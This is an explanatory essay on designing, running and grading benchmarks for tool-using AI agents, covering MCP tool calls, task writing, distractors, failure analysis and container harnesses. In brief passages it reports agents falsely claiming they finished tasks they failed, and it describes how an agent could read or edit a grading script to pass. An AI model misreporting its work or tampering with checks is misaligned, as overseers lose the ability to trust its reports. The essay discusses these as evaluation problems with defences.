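# Building and grading benchmarks for tool-using AI agents on live tool environments

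## What a tool-use benchmark consists of

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent gets work done with software. Each task gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, for example to refund an order that never arrived, and working tools such as a search engine or a customer database. The agent decides which tools to call and in what order. A grader, which may be a program, a language model or both, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers and AI companies use the scores to compare models and to judge whether an agent is ready for real use.

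### The agent loop and its tools

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call.

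During a run, the agent may write files or change records, and its final message may describe those changes wrongly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, which is true only if the reservation exists in the database.

A tool is a function that the agent can call by name. It comes with a short description and a schema that lists its arguments, their types (such as text, number or list) and which ones are required. Xu (2026) notes in *AI Agent Systems* that typed arguments let the software check a call before executing it. This checks only the form of the call, so it catches a missing email address but not a well-formed address that belongs to the wrong customer.

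Developers used to connect agents to tools one pair at a time. Guo, Xu and colleagues point out in *MCP-AgentBench* that, with M agents and N tools, this leads towards M × N separate adapters, with duplicated schemas and inconsistent error reporting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces the adapters with one common interface. An MCP server offers one or more tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can list and call them. The protocol has spread widely, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software libraries a month, according to a release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

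Take an invented shop whose order system sits behind an MCP server. When the agent's software asks for the available tools, the server returns a list like this one, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "find_customer",
      "description": "Look up a customer record by email",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
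        "properties": { "email": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["email"]
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "list_orders",
      "description": "List one customer's orders, with date and status",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "customer_id": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["customer_id"]
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "refund_order",
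      "description": "Refund an order in full",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["order_id"]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

A call consists of a tool's name and its arguments:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_customer",
    "arguments": { "email": "mara@example.com" }
  }
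}
```

The server executes the call and sends back a result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Found customer C-204" }],
  "structuredContent": { "customer_id": "C-204" },
  "isError": false
}
```

Calls can also fail, and the specification distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the server accepted the request but could not carry it out, perhaps because a flight date was in the past. Execution errors are returned as ordinary results with `isError` set to true and an explanation that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again. A live environment, in which working tools execute every call, therefore tests whether the model can recover from errors as well as whether it chooses the right call.

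Since the version of July 28, 2026, MCP itself has kept no memory of earlier calls. A server that has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes as an ordinary argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than session data hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. This should also help benchmark builders, since the link between two calls is now visible in the record of the run.

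### The parts of a benchmark

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a user's request *q*, a starting state *s*₀ of the environment, a set of available tools *A* and an expected outcome *o*\*. A run is one complete attempt by an agent. It produces a trajectory τ, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. An evaluator *E* maps the trajectory to a verdict, *y* = *E*(τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

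Their notation folds the evaluator into the harness, the software that conducts the run. It is worth keeping the two apart. Researchers can hand one recorded trajectory to several graders and compare the verdicts, and a server that failed to start calls for a different repair from a grader that rejected a good answer. For the invented shop, the parts of a task might look like this:

| Part | In the refund task |
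|---|---|
| Request | "Mara (mara@example.com) never received her latest order. Give her the money back." |
| Starting state | Mara is customer C-204. She has an older order, O-881, marked as delivered, and a newer one, O-917, marked as lost. The database holds no refunds. |
| Available tools | `find_customer`, `list_orders` and `refund_order`, plus distractors: plausible tools that the task does not need, such as `issue_store_credit` |
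| Harness | Starts the server, loads the database, connects the agent, stops it after a set number of calls, records the run and passes it to the grader |
| Grader | Checks that the database now holds one refund, for O-917, and no other change |

A careful builder also stores a reference solution, a sequence of calls that solves the task. Anthropic recommends a known working solution for each task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct attempt.

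Terms vary between publications. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript", and it distinguishes the evaluation harness from the "agent harness", the code that wraps the model and runs its loop. A benchmark measures the model and its agent harness together, so the same model can do better or worse with a different agent harness.

### Scripted tests and open tasks

The refund could also serve as a much easier test. Suppose the request reads "Refund order O-917" and the menu offers only `refund_order`. The model has to copy the order ID into one argument. This is a scripted test, in which the builder has already chosen the function and almost completely specified its arguments. It measures whether the model can read a schema and produce a valid call.

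In the open version, the request mentions neither C-204 nor O-917, and the agent has to work its way to them:

1. It calls `find_customer` with Mara's email address and gets back C-204.
2. It calls `list_orders` with C-204 and gets back two orders, with their dates and statuses.
3. It works out that the newer order is the missing one and calls `refund_order` with O-917.

The agent must read the result of the first call before it can write the second, and the result of the second before it can write the third. It also has to pick these tools from a list that includes one for issuing store credit, which would leave Mara without her money.

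The number of calls is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. Guo and colleagues distinguish parallel calls, which are independent, from sequential calls, which depend on one another. Looking up three customers by email address takes three calls but no chaining, because the request already contains the addresses.

Small error rates also compound when calls are chained. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, never recovers from an error, and makes errors independently at each step, it completes a three-step chain in about 73% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is a rough guide at best, because real agents recover from some errors and their errors are probably not independent. Still, it suggests that accuracy on single calls will overstate success on whole tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports results by category for much the same reason, noting that a model can score near the maximum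 on single calls and still fail tasks that run over several turns.

Scripted tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and when a model fails one, the fault is easy to find. Open tasks are closer to what people want agents to do, but they are harder to grade because several sequences of calls may lead to the right result. For example, one agent might list the orders a second time to confirm the status before issuing the refund. Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of calls was too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated.

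### From single calls to MCP servers

The earliest tool-use benchmarks mostly tested individual calls. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has 73 working tools and 314 dialogues that use them, containing 753 calls. It tests three levels of ability, defined using interviews with more than 500 users. At the lowest level, the model sees the tools and has to call the right one. At the middle level, it must first find the tool through a search function, and at the highest, it must plan a series of searches and calls. Only 50 of the dialogues belong to the highest level. Even in those, part of the sequence is fixed, because the model has to run a search before each call to another tool, and each search returns only the closest match.

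API-Bank executed the model's calls rather than only comparing their text. It counted a call as correct if the call performed the same database operations and returned the same results as the annotated one. But it still scored each call individually, against one that a person had chosen in advance.

Other call-level tests added breadth. Two separate 2023 projects are named ToolBench, and the comparison table in *API-Bank* lists 16,464 tools for the larger one and 232 for the smaller. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with single and parallel calls in several programming languages. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al.) describes how comparing the parsed structure of a call with a stored answer lets the test scale to thousands of functions. BFCL later added a test of whether a model abstains when no available tool fits the request.

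The next group of benchmarks added state, meaning data that the agent's calls can change. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent tries to help. ToolSandbox has hidden dependencies between tools, as well as deliberately unsolvable tasks in which the agent should ask instead of acting. WebArena, which tests agents in a web browser, checks the site's own records to see whether an order went through. A mistaken call can do lasting damage here because it changes what later calls will find. A grader can also check the final state without requiring a particular sequence of calls.

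BFCL moved in the same direction. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), the simulated systems behind its multi-turn tasks include a Linux-style file system and a queue of support tickets. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) explains that success depends on the final state of the environment, not only on the sequence of tools. *LoopTool* (2025) describes a further check in BFCL that keeps the older approach, comparing the model's path with a minimal path stored in advance.

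The MCP benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 introduced tools that the benchmark's builders had not written. Because MCP servers share one interface, a builder can take existing servers for search, maps, documents or finance and give them all to the same agent. Agents had more tools to choose from, and tasks began to span more than one server. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these benchmarks, listing about 50 tools on 5 servers for MCPMark and 527 on 70 for LiveMCPBench. Its own benchmark checks claims in the agent's final answer. Many of the requests in these collections don't name any tool, so the agent has to find the ones it needs.

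Guo and colleagues argue that tests of per-call correctness, such as BFCL, underrate some models that do well in practice. Their evidence is thin, since it rests largely on usage reports from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The argument from test design seems stronger to me, because a test with fixed schemas and a stored call cannot measure tool discovery across servers.

Benchmarks that use real servers often leave out tasks that change stored data. Guo and colleagues started from 369 candidate servers and kept 33, dropping every server that had to remember data between tasks, because setting up and resetting that data makes results hard to reproduce. Bandi and colleagues restricted their tasks to reading, so that no run could alter a live service. Neither benchmark could include Mara's refund. MCPMark and Toolathlon instead run checking scripts against live software,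 but people have to write those scripts by hand, which helps explain why the two benchmarks have only 127 and 108 tasks.

### Two questions to ask of any benchmark

A task tests a skill only if an agent needs that skill to complete it. Suppose a builder wants to measure whether an agent can chain tools, but the request includes the order number. The agent can then skip two of the three steps and still issue the correct refund. The grader is right to pass it, but the result is no evidence that the agent can chain tools. The same problem arises when a model can answer a research question from memory without using the search engine.

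Vaghasiya and colleagues assess a grader's accuracy by comparing the benchmark's verdict, *E*(τ), with the judgment of experts who have read the whole trajectory, *H*(τ). A false negative occurs when the grader fails a run in which the agent did the task, perhaps because the agent listed Mara's orders twice and the grader required exactly three calls. A false positive occurs when the grader passes a run in which the agent did not do the task, such as one where it announced a refund but never issued it. In their audit of four benchmark families, the verdict differed from the experts' judgment on 92 of 496 tasks.

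## Writing tasks and tool menus that make the agent find and chain tools

Mara's refund tests chaining only because the request leaves out the customer ID and the order number. Builders have to create such gaps on purpose, through the wording of the task and the menu of tools that comes with it. People may write the tasks under rules, or models may generate them to a specification. Alternatively, an agent may first solve a goal on real servers, and a model may then turn the record of its work into a task.

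### Tasks written by people

Bandi and colleagues gave the human authors of MCP-Atlas a checklist:

- The prompt must not name a server or a tool.
- A model must not be able to answer from memory.
- The correct answer must not change over time.
- There must be only one correct final answer.
- The task must need several tool calls (the target is three to six) and ideally more than one server or a conditional step.

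The rule against names makes the agent find the right tools itself, since an agent whose prompt mentions Slack already knows where to look. Requiring stable, unique answers mainly helps the grader, which compares each answer with facts stored in advance. The target number of tool calls seems to have risen, since the reference solutions in the newest version average 9.8 steps.

One of their published examples asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those started between 2015 and 2023. Nothing in the prompt reveals that the campaign records are in Notion, an application for notes and databases. The reference solution uses three calls to search for the paper, search Notion for the advertising database, and query that database. Only the two Notion calls form a chain,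 because the query uses the ID returned by the Notion search.

The example also shows that the rules are hard to follow. The prompt asks for one campaign, but three campaigns tie at an engagement rate of 15%, and the stored answer includes all three. An agent that followed the prompt literally and reported only one would miss part of the expected answer.

Requiring stable answers also rules out much of what people would want from a connected agent, such as today's share price or the latest change to a shared document.

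Before a task enters MCP-Atlas, an expert runs the reference solution, a subject specialist reviews the task, and another reviewer looks for leaked tool names. A language model then checks the stored facts against the reference solution, and people audit a random sample. The main reason to automate is that each task takes so much work.

### Tasks generated by models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, automated the whole process for agents of the OpenClaw family, which are open-source agents that run from the command line. A user asks for, say, ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty, and three modules built on language models do the rest:

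1. The parser splits the request into actions the agent must perform, objects that must exist and constraints the agent must respect. For Mara's refund, these might be issuing a refund, her lost order, and leaving every other order alone.
2. The generator writes the task, chooses the tools, fills simulated services with data and writes the scoring rules. If no suitable service exists, it builds one and tests it.
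3. The validator checks the format, then checks that every action, object and constraint has a counterpart in the finished task. Finally, a single call to a language model looks for impossible requests, such as one for tomorrow's emails.

If a draft fails, the system retries up to three times before discarding it. Li and colleagues produced 1,040 task environments this way for $80 in API fees, or about eight cents each.

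These checks are weak because none of them involves solving the task. A model reading a draft could easily miss, for example, that two customers share an email address. Li and colleagues report that their tasks match or exceed human-written ones on coherence and clarity, but a coherent task can still be unsolvable or trivial. They also report that scores on the full set and on a 104-task version differ by less than 2%. This shows that the smaller set is an adequate sample of the larger one, but it is much weaker evidence that the tasks are good, because the same generator produced both sets.

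Shepard and Salimans (2026) gave the models that wrote tasks for *AutomationBench* more realistic material. They work at Zapier, which connects business applications, and used outlines of workflows that its customers had tried to automate, along with negative feedback on Zapier's own agents. Several models turned the outlines into tasks in sales, finance, support and three other areas. The builders then made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, giving wrong records names similar to the right ones, placing key facts where only a tool call would reveal them, and writing company policies that override the obvious choice. In one task, the agent has to read a priority policy in a spreadsheet to decide which of two clashing meetings to reschedule.

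To check that the tasks were solvable, they wrote a hint sheet for each one, naming the endpoints to call and giving clues about the parameters. (An endpoint is an address at which an application accepts one kind of request.) The hints never contain the parameter values, because an agent that already had them could skip the calls meant to reveal them. With the hints, even small models scored around 80 to 100%. This is a good check because it takes little work, shows that a task can be done, and separates the difficulty of carrying out a plan from the difficulty of finding one.

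### Tasks distilled from successful runs

Many generators work backwards: they choose a set of tools and then write a question to fit. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, object that nobody may be able to execute the resulting plan, and that its list of "required" tools often includes some that a good solution could do without. They reversed the order, so that an agent finds a working solution before the final task exists:

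1. A program picks two, four or six related tools. The relation between them sets the category of the task, such as tools that share a name across servers or a tool whose output another one needs.
2. A model reads the tool descriptions and writes a realistic goal. Its instructions forbid it to invent file paths, IDs or web addresses.
3. An explorer agent pursues the goal on the live servers for up to 12 turns, and the system records its calls and their results.
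4. A distiller, from a different model family than the explorer, rewrites the goal as a vaguer request with no tool names. It also lists checkpoints, meaning the effects and values that any valid solution should produce.
5. A program scores the explorer's own run against those checkpoints and discards the task if any required effect is missing.

The last step gives each task something like the reference solution that a human expert provides in MCP-Atlas. It also allows tasks whose answers change. 88% of the collection's tasks read live data, and the grader checks the trajectory for effects instead of comparing the final answer with a stored one.

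A weakness of this method is that the explorer's habits can become requirements. In the worked example, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and lists three things: current ticker information, the latest quarterly earnings and a year of price history. The explorer fetched all of these but also pulled yearly balance sheets and income statements, and the distilled task requires both. An agent that supplied only the three listed items would fail. "Financial health" arguably covers the extra statements, but a careful human author would probably have asked for them explicitly. The task also involves no chaining, because none of the explorer's 11 calls depends on another.

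Kamiński and colleagues checked 100 tasks by hand and judged 95 of them valid as written. They traced 261 of the 264 required tool effects in those tasks to a successful call and considered all 261 necessary. They did this audit themselves and knew what they were checking, so it is weaker evidence than an outside review.

The number of drafts the process rejects is not entirely clear. According to the main text, the re-scoring step rejects roughly a quarter, but the appendix attributes that loss to a separate quality validator, which accepted 710 of 959 drafts in the largest generation run and rejected others for faults such as a mismatch between prompt and checkpoints. The builders also applied the re-scoring step late, to the finished collection, and 267 of 1,845 tasks failed it, including 104 of the 750 they had used to compare models. Agents passed only 11.8% of the time on those 104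 tasks, compared with 55.2% on the other 646. Removing them raises every model's score by about six points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Model-written tasks might also favor the models that wrote them. Kamiński and colleagues found that models whose families had contributed tasks scored on average only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks, but individual models varied widely. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest. Leaving out each model's own-family tasks moves GLM-5.1 from second place to third. Spreading authorship over many families, as they did, limits the effect on the overall ranking, but a single model's score can still be skewed.

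### Short menus and distractors

Even with a well-written request, a task is a weak test of whether an agent can find the right tools if the menu holds only the tools it needs. MCP-Atlas offers 6 to 37 tools per task, with an average of 15.2, and the reference solution needs about four of them. The rest are distractors with similar purposes.

For the Castleman task, the menu has 15 tools and the agent needs three. Three of the 12 distractors are other Notion tools, which retrieve a database, a block of text or a page. Four more search Slack channels and conversations, where a campaign might have come up. Others look up who registered a web domain, and an agent can easily rule those out. The Notion tools are better distractors because choosing among them requires knowing what each one returns, not just which application holds the data.

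Kamiński and colleagues found that look-alike distractors made their test almost no harder than random ones did. Their standard menu contains the needed tools plus eight distractors, half of them tools with the same name on other servers. Before the experiment, they predicted that look-alikes would raise the rate of calls to the wrong server by at least 15 points compared with random distractors. The increase was 0.6 points for both models they tested, and success rates barely changed. In a further test with five models, accuracy stayed about the same even when every distractor shared its name with a tool on another server.

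These tests varied the kind of distractor but always included some, so they don't show how much it would help to remove distractors entirely. Bandi and colleagues haven't measured the effect of their own distractors either, and list this as future work. The evidence so far suggests that when a short menu includes the right tools, capable agents seldom confuse them with the others.

### Searching a large catalogue

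In a company with hundreds of connected tools, a person or program first has to choose the tools for the short menu. Some benchmarks include this step or come closer to including it. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks and 527 tools, and MCP-Bench has 104 tasks and 250 tools on 28 servers. AutomationBench has about 500 endpoints in 47 simulated applications, but its agents start with only two tools. One runs a keyword search over endpoint descriptions and returns five results at a time, and the other sends a request to the endpoint the agent chooses. If the first search finds nothing useful, the agent can try other words.

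Kamiński and colleagues measured the cost of losing the prepared menu. They took 150 of their tasks and hid the needed tools among all 1,168 in their catalogue. A retriever, a program that compares the text of the task with each tool's name and description, then showed the agent the closest matches. With eight tools on show, success in single runs fell by 16 to 23 points for the four models tested. Their results for MiniMax-M3, the only model that also ran with the whole catalogue on show, separate two causes:

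| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks with all necessary tools on show | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared short menu | 100% | 44.0% |
| 4 closest matches | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| 8 closest matches | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| 16 closest matches | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 closest matches | 75.3% | 36.7% |
| All 1,168 | 100% | 36.0% |

With eight matches, the menu is about as short as before but often lacks a tool the agent needs, and success falls by 20 points. With all 1,168 tools listed, none is missing, and success falls by 8 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from tools the agent never sees. Across all four models, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when a necessary tool was absent. Each success rate has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the near-tie in the last two rows means little.

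This experiment is limited evidence about agents, because the retriever searched only once, using the wording of the task, and the agent could neither rephrase the query nor ask for more results. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that such a score measures the retriever as much as the agent. The gap between the best and worst of the four models also shrank, from 16.7 points with the prepared menu to 9.3 with eight matches, because the stronger models lost the most.

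AutomationBench lets the agent run its own searches, which makes it a better test of whether agents can discover tools. Shepard and Salimans compared having the agent search Zapier's own set of actions with giving it only the actions the task needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 12.8% of tasks with search and 14.3% without. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 2.0% with search and 3.8% without. Searching cut the weaker model's pass rate nearly in half, but the stronger model's drop of 1.5 points is not much larger than the variation they usually see between runs, which is up to about a point.

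Haiku scored below 4% when it was given the right tools, but around 80% or more with hint sheets that told it which endpoints to call and gave it clues about the parameters. The two figures may come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that finding the tools is a small part of the difficulty. Shepard and Salimans report that agents often give up after a generic search for data finds nothing, or assume that a record is in the customer database when it is in a spreadsheet. In such cases the agent already has the right tool but needs to look in the right place with it.

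A short menu guaranteed to include every needed tool measures tool use, which means choosing among visible options, filling in the arguments and connecting the results. Adding distractors doesn't change this. To measure discovery, a benchmark must let the agent control the search and allow it to miss a needed tool. Builders can check how much discovery contributes by running the same tasks both with the needed tools supplied and with the agent searching for them, as Shepard and Salimans did. If the scores hardly differ, the tasks are testing something other than discovery.

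### Discovery precision and recall

A pass rate doesn't reveal whether an agent found the right tools. Bandi and colleagues defined two diagnostics that address this directly:

- **Discovery precision** = calls to required tools ÷ all tool calls
- **Discovery recall** = required tools called at least once ÷ all required tools

Precision counts calls, so repeated calls matter, while recall counts distinct tools. The required tools are those in the reference solution.

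Suppose an agent handles Mara's request like this:

| Call | Tool | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | Yes |
| 2 | `list_orders` | Yes |
| 3 | `list_orders`, again, to confirm the status | Yes |
| 4 | `issue_store_credit` | No |

Three of the four calls went to required tools, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The agent used two of the three required tools but never called `refund_order`, which lowered recall to 2/3, or about 67%.

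Neither number can replace a grader. An agent that called each required tool once but refunded the older order, O-881, would score 100% on both and still fail the task. If the menu also had a tool that returned a customer's orders directly from an email address, an agent could complete the task in two calls by using that tool and then refunding O-917. Its solution would be correct, but precision would be 50% and recall 33% because the reference solution uses a different set of tools. The diagnostics are therefore more useful for explaining why an agent failed than for deciding whether it failed.

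### How finely the functions are divided

Builders who write their own tools also decide how much each tool does. The shop could offer a single tool that takes Mara's email address and refunds her latest order, so the same request would no longer require the agent to chain tools. It could even combine all its tools into one called `shop`, with an argument that selects whether to find, list or refund. Every run with at least one call would then score 100% on discovery precision and recall, because there would be only one tool to find.

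Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, studied this choice by offering the same functions in four different forms. They wrote 81 scenarios in nine areas, including smart homes, farming and healthcare, and ran nine models on each, for 8,748 runs in total. The user's request and the underlying data stayed the same throughout. On average across the nine models, the results were:

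| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Correct arguments | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, grouped by kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one for reading and one for making changes | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1, for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Merging tools makes it easier to choose a tool but harder to fill in the arguments. An agent with one tool per operation has many tools to choose from but makes simple calls, whereas an agent with a single tool for all operations must specify everything in the arguments. In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the agent made no tool calls, and some of these models then reported that they had finished the task.

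Paschalides and colleagues credit the success of the four-tool version mainly to better arguments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-tool version had nearly the same argument accuracy yet completed no more tasks than the finest version. Chain length is probably also a factor. In their smart-home example, setting the house up for the night takes eight calls with the finest tools, three with the four-tool version and five with either of the coarser ones. The experiment changes the number of calls along with the form of the tools, so their effects can't be separated.

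The models were also small. The largest had 20.9 billion parameters, and most were heavily compressed to fit on one modest graphics card. The servers returned fixed responses. Stronger models may be less sensitive to tool design, but AutomationBench suggests that it still affects them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when Zapier's own actions replaced the applications' raw interfaces, a bigger gain than it got from skipping the search. Shepard and Salimans suspect that the raw descriptions are harder to understand. Benchmarks built on existing MCP servers inherit their developers' choices about how to divide up the tools, so part of any difference in difficulty between two benchmarks may come from tool design.

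### What makes the tasks hard

Success in DynamicMCPBench falls as chains get longer. Across 24 models, agents solved 39% of tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. A task counted as solved only if all three runs succeeded. The hardest categories, at about 14% solved, required the agent to choose between servers or feed one tool's output into another. Tasks built around a single confusing tool were the easiest, at about 40%, which fits the finding that distractors do little harm.

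Errors that compound from step to step would produce this fall, but the longer and shorter tasks are different tasks, so they vary in more than length. Longer tasks tend to involve more servers and more checkpoints, and each checkpoint gives a strict grader another chance to reject a valid run. Chain length is probably the main cause, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

MCP-Atlas offers a view of what goes wrong inside the runs. For each failed task, Bandi and colleagues had a language model compare the trajectory with the reference solution and name the main cause, choosing from 11 types. The newest version reports the results for about 6,900 failures by 20 models:

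| Failure type | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems with tool calls** | | **36.7%** |
| No tool use | Answered from memory | 10.5% |
| Failed error recovery | Repeated a failing call or gave up | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | Chose a tool that could not do the job | 9.0% |
| Malformed call | Chose the right tool but gave bad arguments | 6.9% |
| **Problems with reasoning** | | **63.3%** |
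| Early termination | Stopped before finishing every part | 18.7% |
| Task misunderstanding | Answered a different question | 15.1% |
| Faulty synthesis | Combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Misread response | Took the wrong row or field from a result | 7.6% |
| Hallucinated fact | Stated something that no tool had returned | 4.1% |
| Logical error | Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
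| Constraint violation | Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% |

Choosing the wrong tool accounts for fewer than one failure in ten. More often, agents had access to what they needed but stopped too soon or misused what they had found. The pattern varies widely between models. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40% of its failures, even though the tasks were designed to be unanswerable from memory. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 41% of its failures. Its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in less than 4%, but the share of failures caused by faulty synthesis rose from 11% to 20%. Because these are shares of each model's failures, a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that the error became more common.

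The model that assigned the labels had to pick one of the 11 types, none of which covers a faulty task or a grading mistake. If an agent failed the Castleman task because it reported only one of the three tied campaigns, the table would therefore count it as having misunderstood the task or stopped early. Some of the 63.3% must be failures like this, but Bandi and colleagues don't estimate how much.

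Results from the other benchmarks support the same conclusion, however. In DynamicMCPBench, about half of the unmet checkpoints came from agents that had not gathered all the required evidence, and about a third from agents that never reached a necessary tool. Only 1.5% involved the right tool on the wrong server. In AutomationBench, agents that had to process a dozen emails or eight sales leads often handled some of them correctly and then reported that everything was done. Claude Opus 4.7, the highest-scoring model when the benchmark appeared in April 2026, declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed.

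## The container harness: starting, limiting and recording a run

Because their harness had recorded the runs and a grader had checked the results, Shepard and Salimans could tell that agents were claiming success on failed tasks. Harness settings also affect the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

### What a container does

Most harnesses run the tools, and often the agent program too, inside containers. A container is a set of running programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the computer. The programs inside can access only their own files, processes and network connections, and the harness can cap how much memory and processor time they use. Each container starts from an image, a stored copy of the files and software it needs, so containers that start from the same image begin in the same condition. When the harness deletes a container,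 any changes the agent made inside it disappear.

Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so they confine an agent less securely than virtual machines, which each run their own. Deleting a container doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it, such as sending an email or editing a page on a live website. The harness has to undo those separately, if it can.

### One run from start to reset

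Bandi and colleagues describe a harness of this kind for MCP-Atlas. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe another called ThinkingBox. It runs 507 tasks at five invented companies, including a shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer, and a second language model plays the customer or employee who needs help. Mara's refund would fit in ThinkingBox but not in MCP-Atlas, whose tasks only read data. Between them, the two designs cover these steps:

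1. The harness starts the tool servers. MCP-Atlas pins them to exact versions and restarts their containers for every run. Without pinning, an overnight update that renamed `list_orders` could change the next day's scores.
2. It loads the starting state. In ThinkingBox this is a set of databases with 72 to 231 rows of invented records, identical for every run of a task. For the refund, it would hold Mara's two orders and no refunds.
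3. It shows the agent its tools. MCP-Atlas connects only the servers that the task lists. Each ThinkingBox company has 27 to 38 tools, of which 10 to 16 change data.
4. It restricts network access. MCP-Atlas containers can reach only the addresses on an approved list, which limits both accidental damage and the leaking of data.
5. It checks each call against the tool's schema before executing it. MCP-Atlas checks types, required arguments and some basic values.
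6. It counts and times. MCP-Atlas allows 100 tool calls per task. ThinkingBox allows the simulated customer ten follow-up messages, and a separate cap on the agent's actions ends loops that lead nowhere.
7. It records the run. ThinkingBox stores the conversation, the tool calls and results, the time and tokens used, and the reason the run ended.
8. It stops the run when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.
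9. It passes the record, the final state or both to the grader. ThinkingBox applies the same checks however the run ended, so an agent that issued the right refund but forgot to sign off can still pass.
10. It resets the environment. ThinkingBox's builders accepted a task only if it could return to the same starting state for another attempt.

A harness also needs a rule for faults that the agent did not cause. ThinkingBox repeats a request to the model up to five times when the model's server reports a temporary fault. If a system error still ends the run, the run counts as a failure. This keeps the number of runs equal for every model, but an outage at a provider can lower the scores of its models.

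Since April 2026, MCP-Atlas has retried tool calls that fail for temporary reasons. This is fairly safe for tools that only read data. With a tool such as `refund_order`, however, the first call might succeed but its reply get lost, and a retry would then refund Mara twice. Retries also remove some of the errors that a live environment is supposed to test agents on. ThinkingBox returns tool errors to the agent unrepaired, and Li and colleagues deliberately made a quarter of calls fail in ClawEnvKit to see whether agents recover.

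### Keeping the answers away from the agent

An agent with a command line can usually read the files in its own container. If the grading script for Mara's task were there, the agent could open it, see that the correct outcome is a refund for O-917 and skip the search. It could also edit the script so that every run passes. Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat might come across the script while looking for order data.

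*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 long tasks that involve a command line, a web browser, files and email. Its harness adds the answers and grading files to the container only after the agent program has exited. ThinkingBox hides its checks from both the agent and the simulated customer. ClawEnvKit (Li and colleagues) grades from logs that the tool servers keep, so an agent gets no credit for actions it only described.

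Even in a strict container, answers can also leak if the agent can look them up with a permitted tool. Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, has publicly released 500 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, and several of the benchmark's tools search the web. In a table of results for 20 models, 19 score higher on the public 500 than on the full set. GPT-5.4 passes 75.4% of the public tasks and 70.6% of all tasks, which implies about 66% on the private half. Leaked answers could produce this pattern, but so could an easier public half, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

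### Keeping runs apart

Harnesses often run hundreds of attempts, many of them at the same time. Suppose one run refunds O-917 and the next starts with the database as the first one left it. The second agent finds the refund already there and correctly reports that there is nothing to do. It will pass without doing anything if the grader only checks that a refund exists, and fail despite behaving sensibly if the grader checks for a new one.

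Li, Ko and colleagues run each task 20 times to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed every time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so the researchers require that no two attempts share database rows, cached data or side effects.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, ran a small experiment to test what happens when attempts share state. They replayed fixed tool calls against a local service, without a language model. In each of 200 pairs, run A requested a change to a stored value, and run B then started with fresh task data. The change took effect either immediately or after a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds.

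When both runs used the same service, A's change altered B's result in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the other 50, B's setup overwrote the change before it could affect the result. The problem disappeared when each run had its own storage, and also when the harness waited for A's change to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting B. The harness must wait because a change that arrives after the reset can undo it.

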